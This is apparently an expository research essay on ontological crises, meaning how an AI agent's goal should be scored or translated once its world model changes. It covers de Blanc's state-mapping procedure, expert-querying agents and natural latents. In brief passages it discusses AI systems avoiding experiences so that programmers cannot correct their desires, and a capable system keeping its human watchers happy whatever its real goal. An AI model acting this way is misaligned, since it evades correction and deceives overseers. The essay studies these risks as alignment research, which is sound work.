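The zero default has a further defect. Adding the same amount to the utility of every outcome should make no difference to an agent's choices, because the probabilities of a plan's outcomes add up to 1 and every plan's score therefore moves by that amount. Subtract 1 from every known utility in the example. K falls from 0.60 to −0.40, and the known outcomes of L fall from 0.80 to −0.20. The results are as follows:

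| Default for the unknown outcome | Score of L (K scores 0.60) | Choice | Score of L after subtracting 1 (K scores −0.40) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.56 | K | −0.14 | L |
| Ignore and renormalise | 0.80 | L | −0.20 | L |
| Nearest known state | 0.71 | L | −0.29 | L |

With the zero default, the agent now prefers L. Subtracting 1 from every known utility puts the best known outcome at zero and the worst at −1, but the unknown outcome stays at zero. The agent therefore treats the unknown outcome as equal to the best known outcome, where before it treated it as equal to the worst. Subtracting more than about 0.133 is enough to reverse the choice. Two designers could write down the same preferences on different scales and get agents that behave differently.

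The other two defaults remain consistent after the subtraction, but they are arbitrary, because neither the goal nor the world model gives any reason to value the unknown outcome at 0.80 or 0.5.

### Avoiding inquiry, rushing into it and missing its effects

The same default applies to every plan that leads to learning, so these errors are not random and may not cancel out over many decisions the way random errors might.

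An agent whose known utilities are positive and which scores unrepresentable outcomes as zero by default will tend to avoid inquiry. Let $q$ be the probability that L leads to the unrepresentable outcome. L scores $0.80(1-q)$, which is less than K's 0.60 whenever $q$ is above 25%. The more likely a line of research is to change the agent's view of the world, the lower it scores. Byrnes lists several things that a future AI system might do when its concepts don't clearly determine how to judge a new situation. It might end up disliking everything and do nothing until its competitors overtake it, or it might form a preference more or less at random.

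An agent can also avoid learning deliberately. Byrnes has always avoided cigarettes because he doesn't want to get addicted, and he calls this "deliberate incomplete exploration". An AI system might likewise avoid certain situations because it expects them to change its desires. Its programmers would welcome this if they liked its current desires, but not if they wanted to correct them. Such a system foresees the change and judges it by its current goal, whereas an agent with the zero default avoids L because it scores outcomes it can't represent as zero.

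The opposite bias appears when the goal is to minimise something. If a designer defines utility as minus the amount of damage, for example, every known outcome is worth zero or less, so an agent with the zero default gives a perfect score to any outcome it can't describe. It will eagerly pursue any inquiry that might take it beyond its concepts. Renormalising also encourages this, because the agent then judges a risky inquiry only by the results it can foresee.

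Designers may also encourage this on purpose. Byrnes expects them to reward AI systems for curiosity, because a system that doesn't explore won't learn much. But a curiosity reward rewards novelty whether or not the novelty is any good, and novelty may become a goal in its own right. He wonders whether the system would end up inventing and solving harder and harder maths problems forever.

Galanis (2015), in *The value of information under unawareness*, shows that an agent unaware of some possibilities can do worse with more information. The agent in his model has correct probabilities for the events it is aware of and understands its actions and payoffs, but its awareness varies and it misunderstands what this reveals. This undermines one defence of some bias towards inquiry, which is that information can't hurt a sensible decision-maker, who is always free to ignore it. That claim is true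 in the standard model of a single agent.

The agent may also overlook how learning will affect its goal. In one of Byrnes's examples, a designer gives an AI system the goal "Do what I want you to do". The goal is clear while the system thinks of the designer as a single rational agent. Later it learns that the designer has a brain made of neurons and contradictory wishes that change with the context. The system may still have the same goal, but what the goal refers to is no longer clear. In another example, a system that has been helpful for seven years reads a philosophy book and converts to panpsychism, the view that everything has a mind. It applies its old values to its new picture of the world and finds that it no longer values human lives above those of ants.

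In the second case, the system predicted only that reading the book would teach it more philosophy. It gave no probability to an outcome it couldn't describe, so the plan's score looked ordinary and had no gap for a default to fill. A system that does expect to form new concepts might still get their value wrong. Byrnes suggests that it might start them all at neutral, and so treat things it ought to care about with "callous indifference".

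The same thing can happen when an agent's plan would teach something to the people it serves. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026), also by Byrnes, argues that human goals are underdetermined and open to manipulation, and that a principled line between informing people and manipulating them is very hard to find. An agent that scores its plans by what people want now may have no score for a plan that would change what they want.

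### Judging new concepts by old values

Perhaps the agent could judge a change of ontology like any other action. It would predict, in its current terms, what it would do with the new concepts and what would result, and adopt them if it liked the result by its current values. Constantin argued for this in a series of essays in 2015. On this view, you should refuse a pill that would turn you into a sociopath, even though you would be happy afterwards to be free of concern for other people.

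*Extension & Universality* (2015), part of this series, adds that new concepts should extend what an agent knows without overturning what already worked. For example, discovering that physics is different at very small scales should leave classical mechanics intact at moderate ones. If the new ontology contains the old one plus extra features, the new goal should agree with the old goal about everything the old features describe. More generally, the agent should want a change only if projecting it back onto the old ontology leaves the agent's best choices the same.

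Constantin's example is a statistical model that predicts students' SAT scores from demographic variables. The goal is to minimise the sum of its squared errors. If adding a variable reduces the errors, the larger model is better by the smaller model's own standard. But suppose the change also makes the goal to minimise the squared errors plus the new variable's coefficient. The change isn't necessarily an improvement unless the best model by the new standard also has smaller squared errors than the original.

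This works because both models predict SAT scores. The goal refers only to errors in those predictions, and new variables don't change what an SAT score is. An agent whose goal refers to atoms is worse off, because its goal depends on the part of the model that changes.

The condition about choices is also too strong if taken literally. If the tenant who is thinking of buying a flat learns that interest rates may rise and decides to keep renting, the best choice among the old options has changed, and that change is why the learning was useful. Constantin says the statements still need to be made precise, and a more careful version could allow choices to change because of better predictions.

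The condition that the new goal should agree with the old one wherever the old one applies is more plausible, but it doesn't determine whether the agent should choose L. It requires only that K stay at 0.60 and the known outcomes of L stay at 0.80. Two successor goals could both meet this condition, with one setting $u$ at 0.1 and the other setting it at 0.9. L would score 0.59 under the first, which is lower than K, and 0.83 under the second, which is higher.

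## Translating a goal after the world model has changed

Unlike an agent that is still choosing a plan, an agent that has finished learning has two world models: the old one, in which its designers defined the goal, and a successor that predicts better. To keep planning, it needs a version of the goal that applies to the successor. De Blanc's 2011 paper on ontological crises gives a procedure for computing one. He called the procedure ad hoc and tested it on a single toy problem, but it is precise enough to check by hand, and some of its limits also apply to more ambitious methods.

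### Matching two models state by state

The procedure applies to *finite state models*, which have a finite set of hidden states. At each time step the agent acts, the world moves to a new state that depends on the action and the previous state, and the agent gets a sensor reading that depends only on the new state. Both the new state and the reading can be random. A model with $n$ states consists of an $n \times n$ transition matrix $T^x$ for each action $x$, and an output matrix $A$ with one row for each possible reading. Column $j$ of $T^x$ gives the probability of each next state if the agent takes action $x$ in state $j$. Column $j$ of $A$ gives the probability of each reading in state $j$. The old and new models share the same actions and readings, which de Blanc treats as fixed features of the agent's body.

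Call the old model $O_0$, the new one $O_1$, and the old utility function $U$. The procedure looks for a stochastic map $\phi$ from new states to old ones. For each new state $s$, this map gives a probability distribution over the old states that $s$ might correspond to. The new utility function is $U$ composed with $\phi$, which means averaging the old utilities by those probabilities:

$$U_1(s) = \sum_{o \in O_0} \phi(o \mid s)\, U(o)$$

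Like the map $q$ in the gas example, the map $\phi$ runs from the new model to the old one. But $\phi$ has to cover every new state, while $q$ left out environments with no counterpart in the old model.

De Blanc sets three requirements for $\phi$. It should depend only on the structure of the two models, not on how their states are labeled. If the models are identical apart from their labels (isomorphic), $\phi$ should match each state to its counterpart. If they are nearly isomorphic, $\phi$ should come close to such a matching. He thinks the last requirement is the one that matters in practice, because two models of the same reality should both resemble it, and therefore each other. This argument is less convincing when the old model predicted well but had the wrong structure, as classical physics did.

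To find the map, the procedure also fits a second map from old states to new ones. De Blanc calls it $\phi^{-1}$, although it need not be a true inverse. The two maps should let each model simulate the other, a relation called bisimulation. For example, the agent can predict the effect of an action in the new model by translating the current state into old terms with $\phi$, applying the old transition matrix, and translating the result back with $\phi^{-1}$. This prediction should be close to the new model's direct prediction.

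The measure of closeness is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*,

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i},$$

which is zero when the distributions $p$ and $q$ are the same and grows as $q$ gives less probability to things that are likely under $p$. For two matrices, $D$ is the sum of the divergences between their columns. The procedure picks the pair of maps that minimises

$$\sum_x D(T_1^x \,\|\, \phi^{-1} T_0^x \phi) + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0 \phi) + \sum_x D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi T_1^x \phi^{-1}) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1 \phi^{-1})$$

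The first term measures how badly the old model predicts the new model's transitions, added up over all actions. The second measures how badly it predicts the new model's sensor readings. The last two terms measure the same errors when the new model simulates the old one. (The printed formula has an extra map in each of the two sensor terms, which gives the matrices mismatched sizes. The version here follows the paper's description in words.)

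This sum does not include the utility function, so the map depends only on predictions. If two old states behave alike in every way that the matrices record, the procedure can swap them without changing the sum, even if one has a very high utility and the other a very low one.

### A corridor with one more square

In the paper's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, and if it walks into a wall it stays where it is. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so $U$ is 1 for the fourth square and 0 for the others. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares.

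De Blanc thinks the agent should now stand at the new right end. At a stretch, he would accept the square next to it, since the corridor is longer than expected. He searched for the maps by hill climbing, which starts from random values and keeps making small improvements until none is left. The program found several local optima, meaning solutions that no small change improves. The best result of ten runs was a map $\phi$ with these probabilities:

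| New square | Old first | Old second | Old third | Old fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Third (middle) | 0 | 0.503 | 0.496 | 0 |
| Fourth | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Fifth (right end) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The new end squares correspond to the old end squares, the new second and fourth squares correspond to the old second and third, and the new middle square is split about equally between the old second and third. Composing $U$ with this map gives the five new squares utilities of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, so the agent should walk to the new right end.

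The translation works less well for goals in the middle of the corridor. If the goal had been to stand on the old third square, the same map would give the new fourth square a utility of 1 and the middle square 0.496. The agent would then value the middle square about half as much as the fourth, though the original goal gives no reason to count standing there as half a success. The formula treats uncertainty about which old state a new state corresponds to as if it were a chance of being in one old state or the other.

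The map back from old to new is also rough. If the agent starts in the new middle square, translates it into old terms and translates back, it gets the middle square again only 28% of the time. De Blanc remarks that translating between the two ontologies and back nearly recovers the original information. This is fair when starting from the old model, where every square returns to itself with a probability of about 85% or more.

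Part of this blur comes from the choice of measure. In the forum thread *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one reader asked why the paper uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which isn't symmetric. The sum compares the models in both directions, but the divergence is infinite whenever the approximation gives zero probability to something that can happen. Four old squares can't cover five new ones unless at least one of them divides its probability, so every solution with a finite divergence has to blur the map from old squares to new ones.

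More importantly, $U_1$ is always an average of the old utilities, so it can never leave their range. If the agent discovers something far better or far worse than anything in its old model, its utility under the translated goal will still lie between those of the best and worst outcomes the agent already knew.

De Blanc also acknowledges that he defined the procedure only for finite state models and that it is computationally intractable for large ones. He leaves open what to do if the agent's sensors or motors change, if the two models use time steps of different lengths, or if the states are continuous. He is also uneasy about separating uncertainty about which model is right from uncertainty about which state the world is in. A designer might prefer to use a single model and assign utilities to only some of its states, leaving the agent to generalise them to the rest. He suggests studying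 how people reinterpret their values when their picture of the world changes.

Another reader in the thread thought that looking for specific algorithms was doomed or at least highly premature, because choosing an ontology involves so many hard philosophical problems. That seems too harsh for cases like the corridor. A University of Tartu thesis, *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), argues that the problem is many problems of varying difficulty, including a group that concerns granularity. The corridor is close to that group, since the agent keeps its concept of a square and changes only the number of squares. The example gives little evidence about a change like the one from classical to quantum physics.

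### Keeping the old values and adding new ones

The agent could extend the old utility function, keeping its values wherever the old features apply, instead of mapping every new state back to an old one. Suppose the old model describes a state by three numbers, $(a, b, c)$, and the new one by five, $(a, b, c, d, e)$. The agent can turn a new description into an old one by dropping the last two numbers.

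*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) includes an exact definition that covers this case. Let $\lambda(\xi)$ be the list of old features that describes a course of events $\xi$, and let $\hat\lambda(\xi)$ be the list of new ones. A *linear ontology translation* is a linear function $\Psi$ for which

$$\Psi(\hat\lambda(\xi)) = \lambda(\xi)$$

for every $\xi$. If such a function exists, an agent whose goal is a weighted sum of old features can compute it exactly from the new ones. Dropping $d$ and $e$ is one example. The resulting goal is indifferent to $d$ and $e$, though, and this is harmless only if they don't matter.

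If they do matter, the agent needs new values, and the old ones can't supply them. It can at least limit how much of its goal it has to revise. Vassend (2026), in *A Causal Markov Condition for Value*, breaks a utility function into local terms with the help of a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to their effects. The value that $x$ adds once $y$ is given is $u(x \mid y) = u(x, y) - u(y)$. The proposed condition is that once we hold a variable's direct effects fixed, the value it adds no longer depends on any other variable, except perhaps its own causes. Total utility is then

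$$u(X_1, \dots, X_n) = \sum_k u(X_k \mid \text{direct effects of } X_k)$$

If the agent discovers a shared effect of variables it already knew about, it must add a term for that effect and revise the terms for the effect's direct causes. Every other term stays the same. Vassend's example is a doctor who is deciding whether to give an antibiotic. If the doctor learns that the drug can cause an adverse reaction in patients with a certain risk factor, the doctor has to add a value for the reaction and reconsider the terms for the drug and the risk factor. The values of symptom relief, a short hospital stay and the patient's welfare can stay the same.

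This makes revision much easier, but someone still has to provide the new term, which Vassend's procedure obtains through a query. The result also assumes that the old variables are still in the graph, so it fits the discovery of a side effect better than the discovery that atoms are not basic objects. Work on *reward refactoring*, which rewrites a goal in terms of new features, addresses goals that have several natural extensions.

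### Inferring the goal from past behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's goal from its behaviour. In an online discussion, an AI safety researcher suggested that an agent could use it on itself. In the researcher's example, an agent wants diamonds and believes something like ancient Greek science, so it has spent its time collecting shiny crystals. After learning quantum physics, it no longer knows what its goal refers to. It could replay its past behaviour and ask which utility function, defined on a quantum world, best explains that behaviour. The new goal should then lead to similar behaviour in similar circumstances.

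A commenter objected that this moves the difficulty elsewhere. The agent's past mistakes came from its old ontology, so they were not random. To recognise them as mistakes, the agent would need to explain how its old beliefs and goals produced its behaviour, and that explanation would have to describe the old ontology and how it relates to the new one.

This can go wrong in the corridor. Suppose the agent, believing the corridor had four squares, started at the left end, took three steps to the right without looking, and stopped, confident that it had reached the wall. The real corridor has five squares, so it stopped on the fourth. If the agent later learns the true length and assumes it always knew it, it will conclude that it likes to stand one square from the end. To avoid this mistake, it has to know that it used to believe in a four-square corridor, and then it may as well translate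 the goal directly.

An agent's behaviour also doesn't uniquely determine its goal, since many combinations of a goal, an ontology and a pattern of errors could have produced the same actions. The inferred goal is least reliable for the new options that quantum physics makes available, because the agent has never chosen among them.

### Asking an expert what else matters

In *Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning* (2018), Innes, Lascarides and colleagues tested an agent that starts without some of the concepts its reward depends on. Their running example is a barley farmer who knows about seeds and fertiliser but has never heard of fungus or fungicide. One year the crops come out deformed, and a neighbour explains why.

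The agent in the simulations keeps a network of the variables it knows, their causal links and the reward they lead to. Sometimes two trials match on every variable in its reward function but give different rewards. No function of those variables can fit both results, so the agent asks the expert what else it cares about. In the barley problem, the answer might be that it cares about bad publicity. The agent also asks a question when the expert recommends different actions on two occasions that look identical, to find out how they differed. Each message from the expert contains at most one new variable.

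Innes and colleagues generated ten random decision problems with 21 on-off variables each, which makes over two million possible states. The reward ranged from 0 to 50 and depended on five of the variables. The agent started with only two of the 21, one action and one outcome. In each of 100 runs per problem it received 3,000 pieces of evidence, a mixture of its own trials and expert messages. The measure of success was *policy error*, the average amount of reward the agent's policy loses compared with the best possible one. The results for the problems on which the agent did best and worst were as follows:

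| Agent | Policy error, best problem | Policy error, worst problem |
|---|---|---|
| Starts with 2 variables, asks the expert | 0.34 | 0.97 |
| Starts with 2 variables, never adds any | 1.85 | 3.05 |
| Starts with 2 variables, forgets learned probabilities when it adds one | 0.78 | 1.44 |
| Starts with all 21 variables | 0.08 | 0.03 |

The agent that asks recovers most of what it would otherwise lose. On the best problem, its total reward over the whole learning period was less than 1% higher than that of the agent that never adds variables (70,043 against 69,541), so the gain was mainly in the final policy. When the expert interrupted much more often, total reward on that problem fell to 48,726, partly because every message used up a chance to act.

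*Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (Innes and Lascarides, 2019) extended the approach to tasks with many steps. In one test, a robot that fetches coffee starts out knowing only how to move and whether its owner has coffee. It has to find out about buying and delivering coffee, the rain and the umbrella. In a larger test, with 774,144 combinations of state and action, the agent starts out believing that its only goal is to connect two widgets, but the reward also depends on whether the product matches the quality demanded. The agent learned optimal behaviour in both tests, and did so faster when it kept what it had learned before each discovery.

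They also prove that the agent's long-run policy error falls below the level the expert tolerates, if every hidden variable affects the best policy in some situation. A tolerant expert may therefore leave gaps in the agent's model. In the coffee task, one such expert never mentioned the umbrella because the robot was already doing well enough without it.

These results depend on an expert and a reward signal that an agent in an ontological crisis may not have. The expert has the full and correct model, including which variables the reward depends on, and never gives false advice. A farmer with a knowledgeable neighbour has roughly this kind of help, but a researcher working on something nobody understands does not. The reward reflects the true goal from the start, even while the agent can't tell why a harvest earned a low reward, and the agent is learning what that goal depends on. De Blanc's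 agent has no such signal, and has to work out from two models what its old goal should now mean.

Until they have evidence, these agents use defaults. The 2018 agent assigns a reward of 0, the lowest possible reward in the random problems, to any combination of known factors it has no evidence about. It still tries such combinations because it acts at random 30% of the time. The 2019 agent assumes, until experience shows otherwise, that a newly discovered factor does not affect a state's value. Both defaults are reasonable when mistakes do little harm and the agent gets thousands of attempts, but it may get only one attempt at a plan that changes its whole picture of the world.

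### The successor model is an input

All of these methods require the new model or someone who has it. The sum that determines $\phi$ contains $T_1$ and $A_1$. Extending a function requires knowing which features to extend it to, and inferring a goal from past behaviour requires knowing the world in which it took place. An agent deciding whether to adopt plan L, with its 30% chance of an unrepresentable outcome, has none of this information.

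The agent could commit in advance to translating its goal by de Blanc's procedure. It would then know how it will value the outcome, but not the value itself. The translated value $u$ must lie between the worst and best utilities in the agent's old model, 0 and 1. L scores $0.56 + 0.3u$, so its score must be between 0.56 and 0.86. The familiar plan K scores 0.60, which is within that range, so the agent still can't choose between K and L.

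An agent may also see no reason to look for a better model. If the corridor agent is certain that there are four squares, it will expect counting them to waste time. A translation procedure protects the agent's goal if the agent happens to discover the fifth square, but it doesn't raise the score of a plan to count the squares.

### Translating the goal in advance

Under de Blanc's remedy, the programmer uses a procedure to translate the goal into a family of ontologies before turning the agent on. The agent then starts with a probability for each ontology and a utility for every state in each one.

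For corridors, the family could contain one model for each length $n$. With $U_n$ as the goal translated into the model of length $n$, the score of a plan $p$ is

$$\text{score}(p) = \sum_n P(n) \sum_s P(s \mid p, n)\, U_n(s)$$

Suppose the agent is at the left end and thinks there is a 70% chance that the corridor has four squares and a 30% chance that it has five. A plan of three steps to the right scores 0.7, because it reaches the end only if there are four squares. A plan of four steps scores 1, because the last step reaches the end of the longer corridor and only bumps the agent into the wall in the shorter one. An agent with only the four-square model would score the two plans equally. An agent with both models also has a reason to count the squares, if counting takes little effort and walking takes a lot.

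Within the family of corridor models, the remedy lets the agent score plans before its model changes, which translating the goal afterwards can't do. The successor model is already one of the agent's hypotheses, so finding out the true length only changes some probabilities. But if the corridor turns out to have a staircase, no value of $n$ describes it. The agent must then either explain the staircase away as a feature of some corridor or adopt a model for which it has no translated goal.

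A larger family of models postpones this problem but requires more maps. A model with 20 on-off features has about a million states, so a map between two such models has about a trillion entries, and the programmer needs one map for every model in the family. At the extreme, the family could contain every program, as AIXI's set of hypotheses does. According to *ontology identification*, the problem is sharpest in that case, because the translator would have to find the goal's concepts inside programs that nobody designed to be readable.

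The translations also have to be right almost everywhere. An agent that searches hard for high-scoring outcomes will tend to find whichever states the translation scores too highly, and one bad state with a high score may be enough to attract it. De Blanc could compare the result with his intuitions when there were five squares, but nobody could do this for a million models. Translating a plan's predicted outcome back into familiar terms for people to inspect wouldn't help much either, because an error in the translation would distort what they saw.

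One AI safety researcher argued that the most dangerous result would be a new goal that resembles the old one with a lot of noise added, because people would find that change harder to notice than a bizarre goal. Another researcher replied that a bizarre goal is probably just as dangerous, because a capable system would have reason to keep the people watching it happy whatever its goal was.

Researchers study *natural latents* in the hope that a goal could refer to concepts that every good model of the world must contain. A programmer would then not need to list ontologies.

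## Concepts that should survive a change of model

A designer might try to avoid translation by tying the goal to a concept that every good model has to contain, so that the goal stays defined whatever the agent learns. Temperature is an encouraging precedent, because physicists have changed their minds more than once about what heat is, yet a reading of 20 degrees still means what it used to. Wentworth, who posed the pointers problem, has worked with David Lorell on a mathematical account of which concepts are like this. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* presents the result as a way to connect the internals of one agent's model to those of another's.

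### Two conditions on a concept

Imagine a room with 2,000 cheap thermometers. Each shows the true temperature plus its own random error of about one degree. Divide them into two batches of 1,000 and call the two sets of readings $X_1$ and $X_2$. The temperature, $\Lambda$, then meets two conditions:

- **Mediation.** Once you know $\Lambda$, the first batch tells you nothing more about the second. The batches are correlated only because they measure the same room.
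- **Redundancy.** Either batch is enough to work out $\Lambda$. The average of 1,000 readings is typically off by only 0.03 degrees.

A *natural latent* is a latent variable that explains the correlation between two batches of data and can be inferred from either batch alone. The position of every molecule in the room would explain why the batches agree, but neither batch reveals it. Whether the room is above 20 degrees is easy to infer from either batch, but it leaves most of the correlation unexplained.

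The parts have to be big enough for redundancy to hold. One cheap thermometer doesn't determine the temperature, but any 1,999 out of 2,000 do, which satisfies a weaker form of the condition that requires only that all the parts but one together determine the latent. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) recommends grouping observations into a few large parts, because its error bounds get worse as the number of parts grows.

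### The translation theorem

The theorem compares two models, $M^A$ and $M^B$, with latents $\Lambda^A$ and $\Lambda^B$. It assumes that both models assign the same probability distribution to $X_1$ and $X_2$, and that in each model $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent given that model's latent. $\Lambda^A$ is a function of every $\Lambda^B$ that satisfies these assumptions if and only if $\Lambda^A$ is a natural latent.

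The "if" half has a short proof in the exact case. By redundancy, there are functions $f_1$ and $f_2$ such that $\Lambda^A = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$. Given $\Lambda^B$, the two batches are independent, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are also independent. Since independent quantities that are always equal must be constant, $\Lambda^B$ determines $\Lambda^A$.

For the "only if" half, the second model could use $X_1$ itself as its latent, because $X_2$ adds no information about $X_1$ once $X_1$ is known. A guarantee that covers every possible latent must cover this one, so $\Lambda^A$ must be a function of $X_1$ and, by the same argument, of $X_2$. The theorem has to assume that $\Lambda^A$ is a mediator because a constant is a function of everything and would otherwise pass the test.

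Real concepts meet the conditions only approximately. Let $H(\Lambda \mid X)$ be the uncertainty about $\Lambda$, in bits, that remains after seeing $X$, and let $I(X_1; X_2 \mid \Lambda)$ be the information the batches still carry about each other once $\Lambda$ is known. Then

$$H(\Lambda^A \mid \Lambda^B) \le I(X_1; X_2 \mid \Lambda^B) + H(\Lambda^A \mid X_1) + H(\Lambda^A \mid X_2)$$

If the mediation error is at most $\epsilon_{med}$ and each redundancy error is at most $\epsilon_{red}$, this gives Wentworth and Lorell's bound of $\epsilon_{med} + 2\epsilon_{red}$. They prove it with diagrams, and *Stability of Natural Latents in Information Theoretic Terms* does it with entropies, in two steps:

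$$H(\Lambda^A \mid \Lambda^B) \le I(\Lambda^A; X_1 \mid \Lambda^B) + H(\Lambda^A \mid X_1)$$

$$I(\Lambda^A; X_1 \mid \Lambda^B) \le I(X_1; X_2 \mid \Lambda^B) + H(\Lambda^A \mid X_2)$$

The first line splits the uncertainty about $\Lambda^A$ into the part that $X_1$ would resolve and the part that would remain. The second line holds because the information $X_1$ gives about $\Lambda^A$ is at most the information it gives about $X_2$ plus the uncertainty about $\Lambda^A$ that remains once $X_2$ is known.

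Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin whose unknown bias is equally likely to take any value. Someone flips it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails was more common, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias is an exact mediator between the two batches. Someone who sees only the second batch has an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the majority result in the first, so by the theorem, the bias determines that result to within about 0.12 bits.

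### A successor model that predicts differently

Let $M^A$ be an agent's current model and $M^B$ its successor. Both conditions on $\Lambda^A$ concern only $M^A$, so the agent can check them before it has $M^B$, whereas de Blanc's map needs both models. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use the same check to see whether their concepts will carry over into theories nobody has thought of yet. After the change, the agent can also compute the translation by using $M^B$ to simulate a batch of readings for each value of the new latent, then applying its old rule for getting a temperature from a batch.

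It is awkward to assume that the two models make the same predictions, since an agent usually adopts a successor because it predicts better, and therefore differently. Wentworth and Lorell do allow the models to disagree about anything outside $X_1$ and $X_2$, so a successor can add new instruments as long as it predicts the old thermometers as before.

A small disagreement about $X_1$ and $X_2$ themselves can leave two agents with very different natural latents. An earlier essay from the same project, *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, describes a channel whose input $X_1$ is a million random bits and whose output $X_2$ is also a million bits. One agent is almost sure that the output copies the input, and the other is almost sure that it is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of $2^{-50}$, so the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions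 is only about 50 bits in either direction. But the first agent's natural latent is the whole million-bit message, while the second agent's is empty, and each latent meets its conditions to within a billionth of a bit.

The essay's partial repair is to build the latent by resampling each observable given the others. The two agents then agree to within about 100 bits on what a given value of the latent implies about the channel. The repair extends to other cases, but the bound grows with the number of variables.

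One commenter on the essay doubted that this is a defect, because a few bits of evidence *should* sometimes replace an ontology. For example, a neuroscientist can read one short paper with a decisive experiment and come away with a different picture of the brain. The commenter seems right, and this makes it harder to guarantee anything about plans that lead to learning, since such plans may produce this kind of evidence.

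Still, part of the guarantee survives a change in predictions. The proof of the "if" half uses only one probability distribution, which can be the successor's. The old concept is therefore a function of the new latent as long as $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ match under the successor's distribution. The agent may have been wrong about how warm the room would get, or how often each thermometer fails, provided that the two batches still show the same temperature under its new model. In the channel example, the second agent expects the two ends to have nothing in common, so the first agent's concept has nothing left to refer to. The matching condition is much weaker than full agreement, but the agent can't verify it in advance because it doesn't have the successor yet.

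The theorem in *Natural Latents* isn't robust to approximate agreement, a limitation conceded in author replies in the paper's online discussion, which also point to another version that is robust. *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* states the theorem for programs that compress the same data, and measures information by description length instead of probability. That helps two agents who have already seen the same data, but it is less useful to an agent choosing a plan, because the agent hasn't yet seen the data that would change its mind.

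### Coarse, new and dissolved concepts

The theorem works well when the new model only describes the same things in more detail. For example, if the new model treats a gas as a mixture of nitrogen and oxygen, thermometers behave as before and the model still represents temperature. The theorem guarantees that the old information survives, but not that it is sufficient. If the real aim was comfort, which the old model equated with temperature, the agent may learn that humidity matters too, but its goal will still ignore it.

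A goal still applies to a new possibility if the readings it relies on still agree with each other. A goal about pressure still applies to the strongly compressed gas, because gauges at the two ends of the tank agree. If a plan leads to a room that is freezing at one end and scorching at the other, the temperature readings at the two ends disagree. The room no longer has one temperature, so a goal of keeping it at 20 degrees doesn't determine how bad this outcome is.

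The idea helps most with dissolved concepts. If de Blanc's agent had defined temperature as whatever both batches of readings reveal, instead of by the motion of atoms, its goal would not have changed when quantum physics arrived. The idea doesn't help with Wentworth's example of wanting ghosts to be happy. No two separate sets of observations ever determined how happy the ghosts were, so their happiness was never a natural latent. A commenter on the 2025 paper noted that people often care about things that typical sensors don't come close to determining.

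Plan L has a 30% chance of an outcome the agent can't describe. If the goal depends only on temperature, and the agent is confident that its thermometers will agree whatever it discovers, it can predict the temperature and calculate $u$ from that, even if it can't represent anything else about the outcome. Natural latents can therefore reduce the number of outcomes without a score, but they don't supply a value of $u$ for those that remain.

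### The price of noise

Exact natural latents hardly ever exist. *Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share* takes a random bit and a copy of it, and replaces the copy with an unrelated bit 1% of the time. The two bits still share 0.955 bits of information, but two observers who each see only one of them can no longer compute any informative quantity that they are certain to agree on.

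Its sequel, *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026), works out the best that a concept can do when the two views are Gaussian (bell-curve) variables with correlation $\rho$. It measures redundancy error as what the second view would still teach you about the concept after you have seen the first. If the concept leaves a correlation of $r$ unexplained, the smallest error achievable for both views is

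$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 \frac{1+\rho}{1+r}$$

A concept that explains everything has $r = 0$, and its error approaches half a bit as the views become almost identical. In the thermometer example, this is because a second batch of the same size halves the variance of the temperature estimate, which gives half a bit of information however many thermometers there are. Leaving a little unexplained reduces the error a lot; in one of the essay's cases, giving up 7% of the explanation cuts the redundancy error by 40%. For nearly identical views, the best balance leaves an error of about a fifth of a bit on each condition.

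Half a bit hardly matters when both batches are accurate to a few hundredths of a degree, but it matters more for a goal with a threshold. In the coin example, the average error is small only because the bias is rarely close to one half. When it is close, the two batches disagree about half the time. An agent that chooses its plans carefully may steer towards these borderline cases rather than meet them at random, so the batches could disagree more often than the average error suggests.

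The theorem also requires a concept that the observations nearly determine. In an example from the discussion of *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025), whether a mirror fogs up and whether you get goosebumps both depend on the temperature. Once you know the temperature, neither sign gives you information about the other. If both appear at about the same temperature, then after seeing the mirror, you learn almost nothing more about the temperature from your skin. But you still don't know the temperature, because both signs reveal only whether it is above or below the point at which the mirror fogs.

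That essay tried to prove that such a coarser, nearly determined concept always exists when the looser kind does. In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026), Alfred and Jeremy report finding a fatal flaw in the proof after about 20 hours of working through it. *Redux Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic* supplied a new proof in August 2026. So a concept with the guarantee exists, but it may be cruder than the one in the goal, just as a foggy mirror is too crude to help much when an agent wants exactly 20 degrees.

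Most goals involve many concepts at once, and Sam Eisenstat's *condensation* is the more general theory that covers them. *A Summary of Condensation and Its Relation to Natural Latents* (2026) illustrates it with points in four clusters, which form two groups. A good model has one variable for each cluster's centre, one for each group's centre and one for the shape all the clusters share. If two models of the same data both organise their variables perfectly by the theory's standard, each concept, taken together with the broader ones above it, is a function of its counterpart in the other model. Agreement about a single natural latent is a special case of this result. Because both models must meet the standard, an agent can no longer do the whole check using only its current model.

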